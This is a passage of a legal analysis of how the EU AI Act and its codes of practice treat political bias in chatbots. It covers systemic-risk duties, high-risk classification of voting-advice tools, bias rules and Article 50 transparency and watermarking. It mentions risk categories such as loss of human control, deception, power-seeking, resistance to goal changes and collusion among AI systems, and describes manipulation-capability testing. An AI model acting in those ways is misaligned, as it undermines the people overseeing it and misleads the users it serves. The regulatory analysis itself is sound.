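Several of the examples of systemic risk in *Recital 110* are relevant to biased output. They include negative effects on "democratic processes" and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The recital names "model fairness" among the factors that influence systemic risk. It also notes that international approaches have drawn attention to "harmful bias and discrimination" arising from models, which can put individuals, communities or societies at risk. Those approaches also cover disinformation and harm to privacy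 "with threats to democratic values and human rights".

Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties. The wording here also supports a broad reading less than it may seem to. "Harmful bias and discrimination" could name two separate risks or one, and the text connects disinformation and privacy, not bias, with the threat to democratic values. The reference to democratic processes is more useful because it does not require anything to be false or discriminatory.

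*Article 55* requires providers of models with systemic risk to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

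The article does not list the risks that a provider must assess. That task fell to the Code of Practice.

### Who signed the Code

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last concerns systemic risk, and a company without a systemic-risk model need not sign it. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter, as it had announced in July 2025 (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). It must therefore show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

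*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Meta had declined to sign the Code of Practice. Meta was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026, and neither were the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Article 55 still applies to non-signatories whose models have systemic risk, but the Code's definitions and procedures do not bind them. They have to convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate. Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as the Code itself states.

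### The safety procedure, step by step

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (July 2025) sets out the procedure in full. If the company in Case A has signed this chapter and its model is above the threshold, the company must adopt a written framework that explains how it manages systemic risks. It must then take the following steps before it releases the model.

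1. **Identify the risks.** Every signatory must assess four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The company must also compile its own list of other possible systemic risks. The examples it has to draw on include risks to democratic processes, non-discrimination, and freedom of expression and information.
2. **Build scenarios.** For each risk it has identified, the company describes how harm could come about. For example, undecided voters might rely on the chatbot shortly before a close election, and its lean might change the result.
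3. **Analyse the risks.** The company gathers outside evidence, such as research papers or surveys of people who use the technology, and tests the model with state-of-the-art methods. Some tests must be open-ended so that they can turn up unexpected behaviour. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. **Judge whether the risks are acceptable.** For this it needs risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for later improvements in the model.
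5. **Mitigate.** If a risk is not acceptable, the company may not proceed as planned. It can filter the training data, retrain the model, screen its output or restrict access, and must then repeat the assessment.
6. **Report.** The AI Office must normally receive a Model Report by the day of release. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable, and includes test results and random samples of the model's answers from each relevant test.

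The Model Report must also contain the principles that the company wants the model to follow and the model's system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions it receives before a user types anything. An official could therefore find a written instruction to favour a party. In Case A there is no such instruction, so only tests of the model's answers would reveal the lean.

After release, a company that offers its own chatbot must monitor how the model behaves inside it and give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not punish evaluators for what they publish, and normally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days. Of the Code's measures, this access is probably the most likely to reveal an unnoticed bias, although the company chooses the evaluators under its own published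 criteria, and their access is meant for studying systemic risks.

Incident reports are less promising, because a lawful slant in a chatbot's answers is not the kind of event they cover. The Code sets deadlines for reporting events such as deaths, serious damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights.

### Harmful manipulation and "discriminatory bias"

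Samwald and colleagues define harmful manipulation as the risk that a model enables a "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". This distortion targets large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception and personalised messages. They are particularly concerned about long conversations and about influence that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect. They add that such capabilities could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights.

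This is much broader than Article 5 in some respects. It includes distorted beliefs, so nobody has to show that a person made a different decision, and it does not require significant harm to individuals. Case A and Case B can also both fairly be described as influence that people cannot detect.

But "strategic" and "targeting" suggest that someone is pursuing an aim. The definition easily covers a propagandist who uses a model to write thousands of personalised messages, but not a model that happens to favour two parties to nobody's benefit in particular.

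The Code's glossary offers a way around this, because it defines deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others" and does not require anyone to intend the result. The chatbot in Case A tells many voters that a party suits them when, on their own answers, another would suit them better. If that counts as a false belief, the model deceives them in the Code's sense. But the distortion would still have to be strategic, and calling an accident of training strategic would be a stretch.

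Bias does appear elsewhere in the chapter. An appendix lists possible sources of systemic risk, among them ten "propensities", or tendencies of a model to behave in certain ways:

- misalignment with human intent;
- misalignment with human values;
- a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, for example to manipulate or deceive;
- a tendency to hallucinate, produce misinformation or obscure sources;
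- discriminatory bias;
- unreliable performance;
- lawlessness;
- harmful pursuit of goals, resistance to having them changed, or power-seeking;
- collusion with other AI;
- poor coordination or conflict with other AI.

"Discriminatory bias" is the only entry on the list that mentions bias, and "discriminatory" suggests unequal treatment of people. A tool that softens posts against a building project but leaves posts in favour of it alone arguably discriminates, since the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds of political opinion. However, the Charter mainly binds public authorities, and a company would probably reply that every user gets the same tool. The list is not exhaustive, so a company could add political slant to it, but the Code contains no instruction to do so.

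Earlier drafts gave discrimination a more prominent place. Even so, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, complained in its comments on the first draft that the taxonomy of systemic risks dealt with bias and discrimination last and "quite narrowly", despite plentiful evidence of bias in existing models (CDT, 2024). In the final version, discrimination is not among the four risks that every signatory must assess, and appears only as an example for the company's own list and as a possible source of other risks.

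### What providers test

Companies' published frameworks mostly treat manipulation as a capability that somebody might misuse. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without further safeguards could cause severe harm. A model reaches the level for manipulation if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and severe harm would be reasonably likely to result. In November 2025 the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this level.

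In March 2026 Google DeepMind published experiments in which more than 10,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India talked to a model about public policy, finance or health. The researchers recorded how often the model used manipulative tactics and whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. The model could manipulate when instructed to, and it changed some participants' beliefs and behaviour. But the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict their effect, and results varied between topics and countries. A company therefore cannot infer one from the other, or rely on a test in a single country.

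OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. Its original *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of serious risk. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o under that framework in 2024, it measured how much the model's articles and conversations changed people's political opinions, compared with articles by professional writers. The model was not more persuasive overall, but it did better than the human writers in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk from the model's text as just inside the "medium" band.

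In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked categories. It said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. A few months later it signed the Code, which obliges it to assess harmful manipulation for every model with systemic risk, even if its own framework does not track that category. The Code also requires measurable tiers for this risk, so usage rules and investigations alone would not meet its requirements.

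These tests would be unlikely to detect the lean in Case A because they measure a model's capability to manipulate. Researchers usually measure this by telling the model to change people's minds and seeing how well it succeeds. To find an unintended lean, they have to give the model ordinary tasks, with no instruction to persuade, and look for a pattern across many answers. A model could be poor at persuasion and still tilt every summary it writes in the same direction, or be very persuasive on request and balanced the rest of the time.

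A model's capabilities and propensities are not independent, since a given lean presumably does more damage in a model that people find convincing. But the Code requires companies to define their risk tiers in terms of capabilities, while they "may additionally" take propensities into account. A signatory could thus set a tier for harmful manipulation, show that its model falls below it and never check which way the model leans by default. OpenAI and Anthropic did publish tests of their models' political slant in autumn 2025, but not as part of their frameworks for severe risks.

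### Can biased output be a systemic risk?

Tsirtsis and colleagues describe systemic risks as illegal, false or discriminatory content, or disinformation, that spreads at scale. They think bias in a rewritten text is unlikely to meet that threshold.

Their argument has a weak point. They cite Article 3(65) for this description, but the wording comes from Recital 110, and the article itself is broader. It covers negative effects on fundamental rights or society as a whole and does not require that content be false or discriminatory. The recital's examples are not exhaustive either. One of them is harmful bias, which Tsirtsis and colleagues quote in a footnote without explaining why biased rewriting would fall outside it. (They also describe the Act as not yet in force, although Article 55 has applied since August 2025.)

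Their own experiments support a better argument for their conclusion. Article 3(65) requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Tsirtsis and colleagues found broadly similar slants in models from several companies, including some with only about 8 billion parameters. It is difficult to call the slant specific to leading models if a small model that anyone can download slants posts in much the same way.

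Supporters of a wider reading could answer that the risk lies in the slant's effects on society, which do depend on capabilities. Voters are more likely to consult and believe a chatbot that answers well. Recital 110 partly supports this argument, because it describes systemic risks as increasing with both capabilities and reach. The Code also lists the number of users as a possible source of risk. It endorses the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, which plausibly include the long-term effects of slanted chatbots.

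The wider reading seems right about where a provider has to start. A signatory must consider risks to democratic processes when it compiles its list, and could hardly justify ignoring a well-documented political lean in a chatbot with millions of users. But it can then decide that the lean is not specific to high-impact capabilities, or that its impact is not significant, and take the analysis no further. It must describe its reasoning in the Model Report, but outsiders may never read it, because the Code requires a public summary only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The AI Office could disagree, and its view will matter more than any close reading of the recital.

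### Case A and Case B

Case A has a fair chance of counting as a systemic risk if the model is above the threshold. The subject is an election, the lean affects many thousands of conversations, and the company runs the chatbot itself, so it has to monitor the model's behaviour there. Under Tsirtsis and colleagues' reading, the company could still treat the lean as ordinary bias and do nothing under Article 55. Under the wider reading, it would have to assess the effect on democratic processes, probably by giving the chatbot the same voter profiles many times and comparing its recommendations with the parties' programmes. If it judged the risk unacceptable, it would have to reduce the lean before offering the model or continuing to offer it.

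Under either reading, the company must assess harmful manipulation, but if it tested only how persuasive the model can be, it could pass that assessment without noticing the slant in the model's output.

In Case B, the duties fall on the company that supplied the model. The platform is not the model's provider and has no duties under Article 55, unless it modifies the model so heavily that it becomes the provider of a new one. The supplier must take foreseeable uses into account, and a writing assistant on a social network is easy to foresee. The Code requires the supplier to monitor the model in its own products, but does not clearly extend this duty to customers' products.

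The subject matter further weakens the case for systemic risk, because a dispute about flats beside a park is far from the risks that Article 3(65) describes, even if the tool misrepresents an entire neighbourhood. The case is stronger if the same model softens posts on many subjects across several platforms, because the effect then spreads through the value chain, as the definition requires. However, no single platform would see the whole pattern, and the supplier would see it only if it checked for it.

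If the softening comes from the platform's own instructions to the tool, such as an instruction to keep discussions friendly, the supplier could test its model thoroughly and find nothing wrong. If the platform uses a small model with an open-source licence, the supplier may not have to produce either a risk assessment or the documentation in which a bias field would appear.

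## When a chatbot counts as high-risk, and the bias rules that then apply

The AI Act's most detailed rules on bias are in Chapter III, on high-risk AI systems. Article 53 only requires a model's provider to describe any methods it used to detect bias, but the provider of a high-risk system must look for certain biases in its data and take measures against them.

Articles 9 to 15, which contain the main requirements, apply only to high-risk systems, not to all large language models. A language model becomes a system only when somebody builds it into one, and a general-purpose chatbot is high-risk only if its intended purpose includes a use that the Act classifies as high-risk. For the uses discussed here, the rules start on 2 December 2027, so they don't yet apply to any chatbot.

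### Article 6 and the intended purpose

Article 6 makes a system high-risk in two situations. The first covers AI in products, such as medical devices, that an outside body has to check under EU product law, and it has little to do with political slant. The second covers systems intended for a use listed in Annex III. The annex lists only specific uses within eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and democratic processes.

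Slant could matter in several of these areas. For example, a tool that marks school essays is high-risk because it evaluates learning outcomes, and it might give lower marks to essays that defend a particular party. But the entry closest to Case A is point 8(b), which covers systems intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote.

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, advertising, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. A chatbot that a company sells as a way to win over voters is therefore high-risk, whether or not it changes any votes. If a chatbot without that intended purpose accidentally changes thousands of votes, it may not be high-risk. The ban on manipulation in Article 5 is different because an unintended effect can trigger it.

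Read literally, the definition also means that the high-risk category mainly covers providers that are open about what their product is for. A company that secretly tuned its chatbot to favour a political party would be unlikely to state that purpose in its advertising or manual.

The most detailed guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The final version is due by the end of 2026, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's analysis *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026). The guidelines still appeared to be a draft in early December, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

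### Systems that influence elections

Point 8(b) covers a system if its provider intends it to influence an election or people's voting behaviour and people are directly exposed to its output. The European Commission counts turnout as voting behaviour, so a chatbot designed to discourage people from voting would qualify. The point applies to local and national elections and referendums, whether a party, a campaign group or a company uses the system.

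The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page lists a dozen examples, including the six in this table.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voting-advice tool that matches a voter's answers with parties' positions | Yes | Personal recommendations can steer voters towards a party |
| Chatbot that political actors use to persuade voters | Yes | Its purpose is to affect opinions and, ultimately, votes |
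| System that targets political advertising | Yes | Its purpose is to influence potential voters |
| Election authority's chatbot on when and where to vote | No | It gives neutral information |
| Generator of slogans that a party reviews and delivers itself | No | It only helps to prepare campaign material |
| Tool that checks the tone of campaign texts written by people | Exempt | It only improves finished human work |

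Excluding the slogan generator is odd, because a slogan has hardly any purpose except to win votes. The condition of direct exposure explains the exclusion better, since party staff receive the system's output before voters do. A party could therefore have a model write all its leaflets without using a high-risk system, but it would be using one if it had the same model persuade voters through a chatbot on its website.

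The exemption in the last row comes from Article 6(3), which the Commission calls a filter. It covers systems that pose no significant risk because, for example, they perform a narrow procedural task or improve work that a person has already completed. A provider that relies on it must document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database. Systems that profile people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as their interests or behaviour, never qualify.

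Case D, also invented, is the clearest example of the category. A newspaper licenses a general-purpose model and uses it to build a chatbot called "Find your party". The chatbot discusses twenty issues with a voter, compares the voter's answers with the parties' programmes and names the closest match. Like the chatbot in Case A, it recommends two parties more often than the voters' answers justify.

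Case D is high-risk because the newspaper offers the tool for voting advice and voters read its recommendations directly. The filter would probably not exempt it, since working out someone's politics from their answers looks like profiling. An older kind of voting-advice website, with a fixed questionnaire and scoring formula, would fall entirely outside the rules because the Commission does not regard such a site as an AI system.

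### General-purpose chatbots

The draft is much less clear about chatbots that are not sold as voting advisers but give voting advice when asked. The European Commission writes that a system is high-risk only if it is aimed at influencing elections, and that being "incidentally capable" of doing so is not enough. The draft excludes general-purpose systems with sufficient safeguards, such as a chatbot that clearly refuses to give voting advice. A chatbot can also avoid the high-risk category by giving only neutral, factual information, such as how to register or where to find a party's official website.

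However, the Commission's general principles are broader. If a provider presents a system as suitable for all kinds of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass" those uses. This applies particularly when they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A sentence in the terms of service does not exclude these uses if the provider's examples or advertising promote them.

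EPD infers that a chatbot without a safeguard against election questions could count as a voting-advice tool. It welcomes this result but finds it "somewhat buried in the drafting", and wants the Commission to specify which safeguards would be enough. A year earlier, EPD (2025) criticised point 8(b) itself, arguing that it is hard to prove the intent behind a system with many uses.

The broader approach stops a company from avoiding the rules by describing its product vaguely. But it is hard to reconcile with the Act, which treats reasonably foreseeable misuse as outside a system's intended purpose. Taken literally, the broader approach would also make an ordinary chatbot high-risk for recruitment and credit scoring unless the provider had excluded those uses too. The narrower approach fits the wording of point 8(b) better, though a cautious company would plan for the broader one.

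The easiest way to do that is to make the chatbot refuse to recommend parties. This removes the advice in Case A without making the chatbot more balanced on other political questions. A user could still ask it to summarise the debate on a wealth tax and receive a one-sided answer. A slanted comparison of the parties' tax plans is a harder case. It is not the neutral information that the Commission describes, but the draft contains no test of neutrality.

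### Companies that repurpose a chatbot

The newspaper in Case D is a provider in the ordinary way, because it built its tool and offers it under its own name. Article 25 covers companies that take over a system somebody else has already put on the market. They become its provider if they:

- put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system;
- substantially modify a high-risk system, and it remains high-risk;
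- change the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

For instance, a campaign consultancy might instruct a finished general-purpose chatbot to promote a candidate and put it on the candidate's website. The consultancy would then have to meet the provider's obligations, even if it had never trained a model.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of a tool such as ChatGPT defines its intended purpose and may therefore take on these obligations. That makes sense for the consultancy, but less sense for Case A, where the user is a private voter. The Act does not treat that voter as a deployer, and nobody would expect them to examine the chatbot for bias.

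Once the consultancy becomes the provider, the original company no longer counts as the provider of that system. Article 25, as amended by the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the original company to cooperate by supplying documentation, describing known limitations and failures, and giving technical access for testing. But it owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exclusion, which also helps a chatbot company stay out of the high-risk category, may leave the consultancy to deal with biases in a model it knows little about.

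The newspaper is in a somewhat better position because Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. The newspaper could use this agreement to ask how the supplier tested the model for political slant.

### Which biases Article 10 covers

Article 10 regulates the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, a provider must examine these data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited under EU law. It must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases it has identified.

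Political bias is not one of the three. The lean in Case D endangers nobody's health, and it is probably not prohibited discrimination, because every voter gets the same slanted tool and the EU's main equality directives cover grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability and age, but not political opinion. If the lean counts at all, it must be for its impact on fundamental rights.

There is a good argument that the bias rules cover a voting-advice tool's preference for certain parties. According to the European Commission's *Recital 62* page, election systems are high-risk because they could allow undue outside interference with the right to vote and harm democracy and the rule of law. It would be strange for the bias rules to ignore such a preference when these are the reasons for the classification. A newspaper whose tool covers a national election could object that the recital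 cites Article 39 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which concerns elections to the European Parliament. But point 8(b) of Annex III doesn't distinguish between European and national elections, and the Charter also protects people's freedom to receive information.

A political lean can fall under Article 10 even if it does not discriminate against a protected group, at least in a system intended to influence votes. The argument is weaker for other high-risk systems. If a recruitment chatbot makes a one-sided remark about taxes to an applicant, it is hard to say which fundamental right the remark harms.

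Article 10 also requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the place where people will use the system. A Dutch voting-advice tool that relied on American political categories might fail this requirement, even if its recommendations favoured no one.

A more practical difficulty is that the newspaper did not train the model and cannot inspect the trillions of words it was trained on. Under Article 10(6), only the testing data have to meet the criteria if developing a system involves no training of models. The newspaper might rely on this because it only wrote instructions for somebody else's model. A regulator could reply that the tool depends on a trained model, whoever trained it. The text does not settle this point, which determines whether anyone has to examine the model's original training data for political slant.

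### Risk management, oversight and feedback loops

Bias can also come from the instructions a company gives its chatbot, which are not training data. Article 9 covers such bias because it applies to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights whatever their technical cause. The provider must identify these risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and repeat the process throughout the system's life. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it set in advance.

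For Case D, the newspaper could create a few thousand voter profiles, use the party programmes to determine which party fits each profile best, and count how often the tool names a different one. The newspaper could also limit how far any party's share of the recommendations may exceed its share of the correct matches. The Dutch data protection authority has run a similar test on general-purpose chatbots.

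The same test would help with Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy that providers must state in the instructions for use. Political bias in voting advice is partly an accuracy problem, because a recommendation can fail to match the voter's own answers. A summary of a political debate has no comparable correct answer.

Article 15 also covers feedback loops, in which biased output influences the data a system later learns from. Suppose "Find your party" keeps learning from users' ratings, and supporters of the two favoured parties are the most likely to rate their result as helpful. The tool would then learn to recommend those parties even more often. Providers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible, but only in systems that continue to learn after they reach the market. The rule does not apply if the newspaper's tool stays fixed between updates, even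 if slanted answers spread across the internet and end up in the training data of later models.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it, and must remain aware of automation bias. These rules work well for an official who checks a proposed decision on a benefit claim. In Case D, nobody at the newspaper sees a recommendation before the voter does, and the lean would not be visible in a single recommendation. For oversight to be useful, an editor would need to check the overall pattern of recommendations regularly and be able to take the tool offline.

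### Impact assessments

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. According to the *Article 27* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain systems used in essential services, such as credit-scoring systems. They must describe who might be affected, what harm could result and what they will do if it occurs.

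A city council that offered a voting-advice chatbot would therefore need an assessment. A commercial newspaper and most political parties probably would not, even though point 8(b) is largely about systems that parties and campaigns use. A public broadcaster would find it harder to argue that it provides no public service.

Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had published a draft template for these assessments, with comments open until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final template and report the results to the authority that supervises them.

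Other practical guidance is still missing. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, according to Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a research note for the European Parliament. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the rules that standard covers. There is no harmonised standard yet for bias in data.

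France is due to elect a president in spring 2027, before the delayed requirements take effect in December. A voting-advice chatbot for that election will not have to meet any of them, and they may still not apply to it afterwards if its design does not change significantly.

### Using people's political opinions to test for bias

EU data protection law treats political opinions as sensitive data, which companies may process only in limited circumstances. The original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus on AI moved this permission to Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Article 4a already applies, so the companies in Case A and Case B could both use it.

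The permission covers the same three kinds of bias as Article 10. A company that wants to examine a political lean must therefore first argue that the lean is likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to prohibited discrimination, and the processing must also be strictly necessary. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection bodies had urged legislators in January 2026 to keep the permission within these kinds of limits.

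Several conditions then apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient.
- The company limits reuse of the data and protects them with measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and no other party receives the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
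- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data.

Most tests for political lean fail the first condition. Invented voter profiles are enough to test whether a chatbot recommends two parties too often, so the company in Case A would not need real voters' opinions for that, though it might need them to study sycophancy. If a chatbot remembers months of conversations and gradually adapts its answers to each user's politics, short invented profiles may not reproduce the effect.

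Outside researchers gain little from Article 4a. It authorises only providers and deployers, and its ban on sharing means a company cannot use it to give users' conversations to a university. Researchers who want such data need another legal basis.

### Case A and Case B

Whether the chatbot in Case A is high-risk depends on which part of the Commission's draft guidelines prevails. The company advertises it as an assistant for everyday tasks and has never promoted voting advice, which supports the company's position if a chatbot is high-risk only when its provider specifically intends it to influence votes. But the company has not excluded voting advice either, and the chatbot readily names parties when asked. If the final guidelines keep the broader approach, the company will have to stop the chatbot from giving such advice or meet the same requirements as the newspaper in Case D.

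This makes the company's description of its product unusually important. The two chatbots could run on the same model, give the same voter the same recommendation and have the same lean. But the newspaper would have to look for the lean because it calls its product a voting-advice tool, while the company in Case A might not have to.

Case B is not high-risk. The platform offers the button to improve people's writing, which has nothing to do with elections. It would still not be high-risk if the town held a referendum on the flats and the softened posts affected the result, because the influence would be incidental to that purpose.

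The answer would change if the platform offered the button to campaigners as a way to win over undecided voters. The platform might then invoke the filter, since the button works on posts that people have already written. The European Commission applies the filter to a tool that suggests new wording for campaign texts, but there the rewording serves the party's own message. In its example of a tool that edits judges' decisions, the Commission specifies that the tool improves the style "without changing the content". A button that turns "I am against this" into "I have some concerns" does change the content, so the platform's case for using the filter would be weak.

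## Disclosure, marking and labelling of AI-generated text (Article 50)

The transparency duties in Article 50 apply whether or not an AI system is high-risk, and they took effect on 2 August 2026. Three of them concern text. Article 50(1) requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, and Article 50(4) requires deployers to label some of the texts they publish.

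The European Commission explains how it interprets these duties in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026, C(2026) 5054). Like its other guidelines, these do not bind the courts. The Commission says Article 50 is meant to reduce risks such as deception, misinformation and "manipulation at scale", and to limit harm to democratic processes. It also wants people to rely less blindly on chatbots and to "calibrate their trust" in what they read. Slanted text is relevant to all of these aims, but none of the three duties requires anyone to check text for slant.

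### Who has to comply, and from when

Article 50 applies to AI systems, including general-purpose chatbots, but not to the models inside them, so a travel agency that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model is itself responsible for complying. The European Commission encourages model developers to build marking into their models so that the companies that license them can rely on it. The Commission also says that marking may form part of the risk mitigation that Article 55 requires for models with systemic risk.

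A finished system has to meet Article 50 even if it is released under an open-source licence. A developer that releases only a model has no duties under the article. If the platform in Case B used a small open-source model, the platform alone would be responsible for marking.

Private individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes do not have to label its output, but the provider of the tool must still mark it. Platforms that only distribute what other people made with AI do not have to label it either, though the Commission encourages them to preserve any marks.

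Providers of systems that were already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking the systems' output. They had no extra time to start telling people when they are dealing with an AI. A company that breaches Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

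### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50(1) applies to systems that providers intend to interact directly with people. The European Commission looks for a two-way exchange with a "genuine conversational or responsive character", and a single question and reply can be enough. Chatbots, voice assistants and AI accounts that talk to people on social media qualify.

The user receives a notice by the start of the first interaction. A sentence such as "You are interacting with an AI system" at the top of the chat would be enough, but a clause in the terms of service or a vague word like "assistant" would not. One prominent notice is usually sufficient, but the Commission expects reminders where users are more likely to be misled, such as when they receive financial, legal or health advice. The Commission does not mention voting advice, but its list of examples is not exhaustive.

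A provider can omit the notice if it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI. The Commission interprets this exception narrowly. There must be "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience. If a chatbot is open to the general public, its provider must also consider children, older people and others who may not realise it is an AI.

The duty does not extend to several kinds of tool that can also influence what people read and write:

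- text auto-completion;
- automated translation;
- recommender systems, which select or rank existing content;
- search that finds existing content without generating or changing any.

Auto-completion is the most important of these for subtle bias. For example, software might keep offering phrases that favour one side to someone writing a comment about a referendum. The writer may accept them because they are convenient, without thinking of them as advice from anyone. The Commission's exclusion makes sense if the concern is that people might mistake a machine for a human, since nobody thinks a person is finishing their sentences, but it makes less sense if the concern is misplaced trust.

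Even where a notice is required, it only has to inform people that they are interacting with an AI system. The provider does not have to explain how the chatbot selects arguments or disclose an instruction to avoid certain topics.

### Machine-readable marking

Article 50(2) applies to providers of systems that generate or alter text, images, audio or video. It can also cover text that a person and an AI wrote together. Providers must mark the output in a way that software can read and make available a means of detecting the mark.

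Article 50(5) requires providers to give people the relevant information by the time of their first exposure to the content. The European Commission interprets "first exposure" here as the moment when someone who wants to verify a text opens the detection tool, so readers who don't suspect that a text is AI-generated aren't told. Brittney Ball, a documentation engineer, calls this "Machine-Only Transparency" in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (2026).

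Some output needs no mark, including single words, image captions, source code and messages that only other machines read. The exceptions for standard editing and for changes that do not substantially alter the user's input matter more for biased text.

### Where editing ends and rewriting begins

The European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication, for example with small changes to grammar and readability. Editing is no longer standard if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". Much the same test applies to the exception for insubstantial alterations, and the Commission wants a case-by-case assessment.

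| What the tool does to a text | Must the provider mark the result? |
| --- | --- |
| Corrects spelling and grammar | No |
| Polishes the style slightly without changing the substance or message | No |
| Translates it | No |
| Summarises it | Yes |
| Rewrites it so that style, structure and meaning change | Yes |

Including summaries is sensible, because a summary can slant a debate by leaving things out. Both the one-sided wealth-tax summary and a balanced one would need a mark.

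The exemption for translation is harder to justify. A translator has to choose between "reform" and "cuts", or between "militant" and "fighter", and a model could consistently use one side's vocabulary. The Commission presumably had faithful translations in mind, but it lists AI-generated translations as exempt without requiring them to be faithful.

The general test also differs slightly from the example of rewriting. Under the test, a material change to meaning, style *or* intent takes a text out of standard editing, whereas the example refers to changes to style, structure *and* meaning. A tool that weakens a writer's opinion but keeps the style and sentence structure therefore falls outside standard editing under the test, but doesn't match the example. The test should prevail, since an example can hardly narrow the rule it illustrates.

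The exceptions apply to each text separately, but communication bias is a pattern across many texts. Changing "I strongly oppose this" to "I oppose this" looks like minor polishing. If a tool makes changes of that size to a hundred thousand posts, and nearly all the changes weaken the same side, each post may still qualify for the exception.

### The Code of Practice on AI-generated content

Providers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June. It is voluntary and separate from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its first section covers marking and detection by providers, and its second covers labelling by deployers.

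The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have assessed the Code as adequate. Authorities will therefore mainly check whether signatories follow it, although signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. Companies that have not signed must show that their own methods work, for example by comparing them with the Code's measures.

On 18 November the European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the providers' section. So did Meta, which had refused to sign the General-Purpose AI Code. Amazon, Apple and xAI were not on the list. The deployers included Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and several news sites, such as Lithuania's 15min and Delfi.

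For most content, the Code requires providers to use both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The metadata is attached to the file and states that an AI generated or altered the content. The watermark is embedded in the content. Text in a PDF or Word document can carry both, but plain text in a chat window or social media post has nowhere to store metadata, so it can carry only the watermark.

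Providers do not have to watermark texts shorter than 200 tokens. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026), Uuk equates this to roughly 150 words and reports that the drafters discussed the threshold with major providers. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarking harms writing quality only in very short texts.

### How a text watermark works

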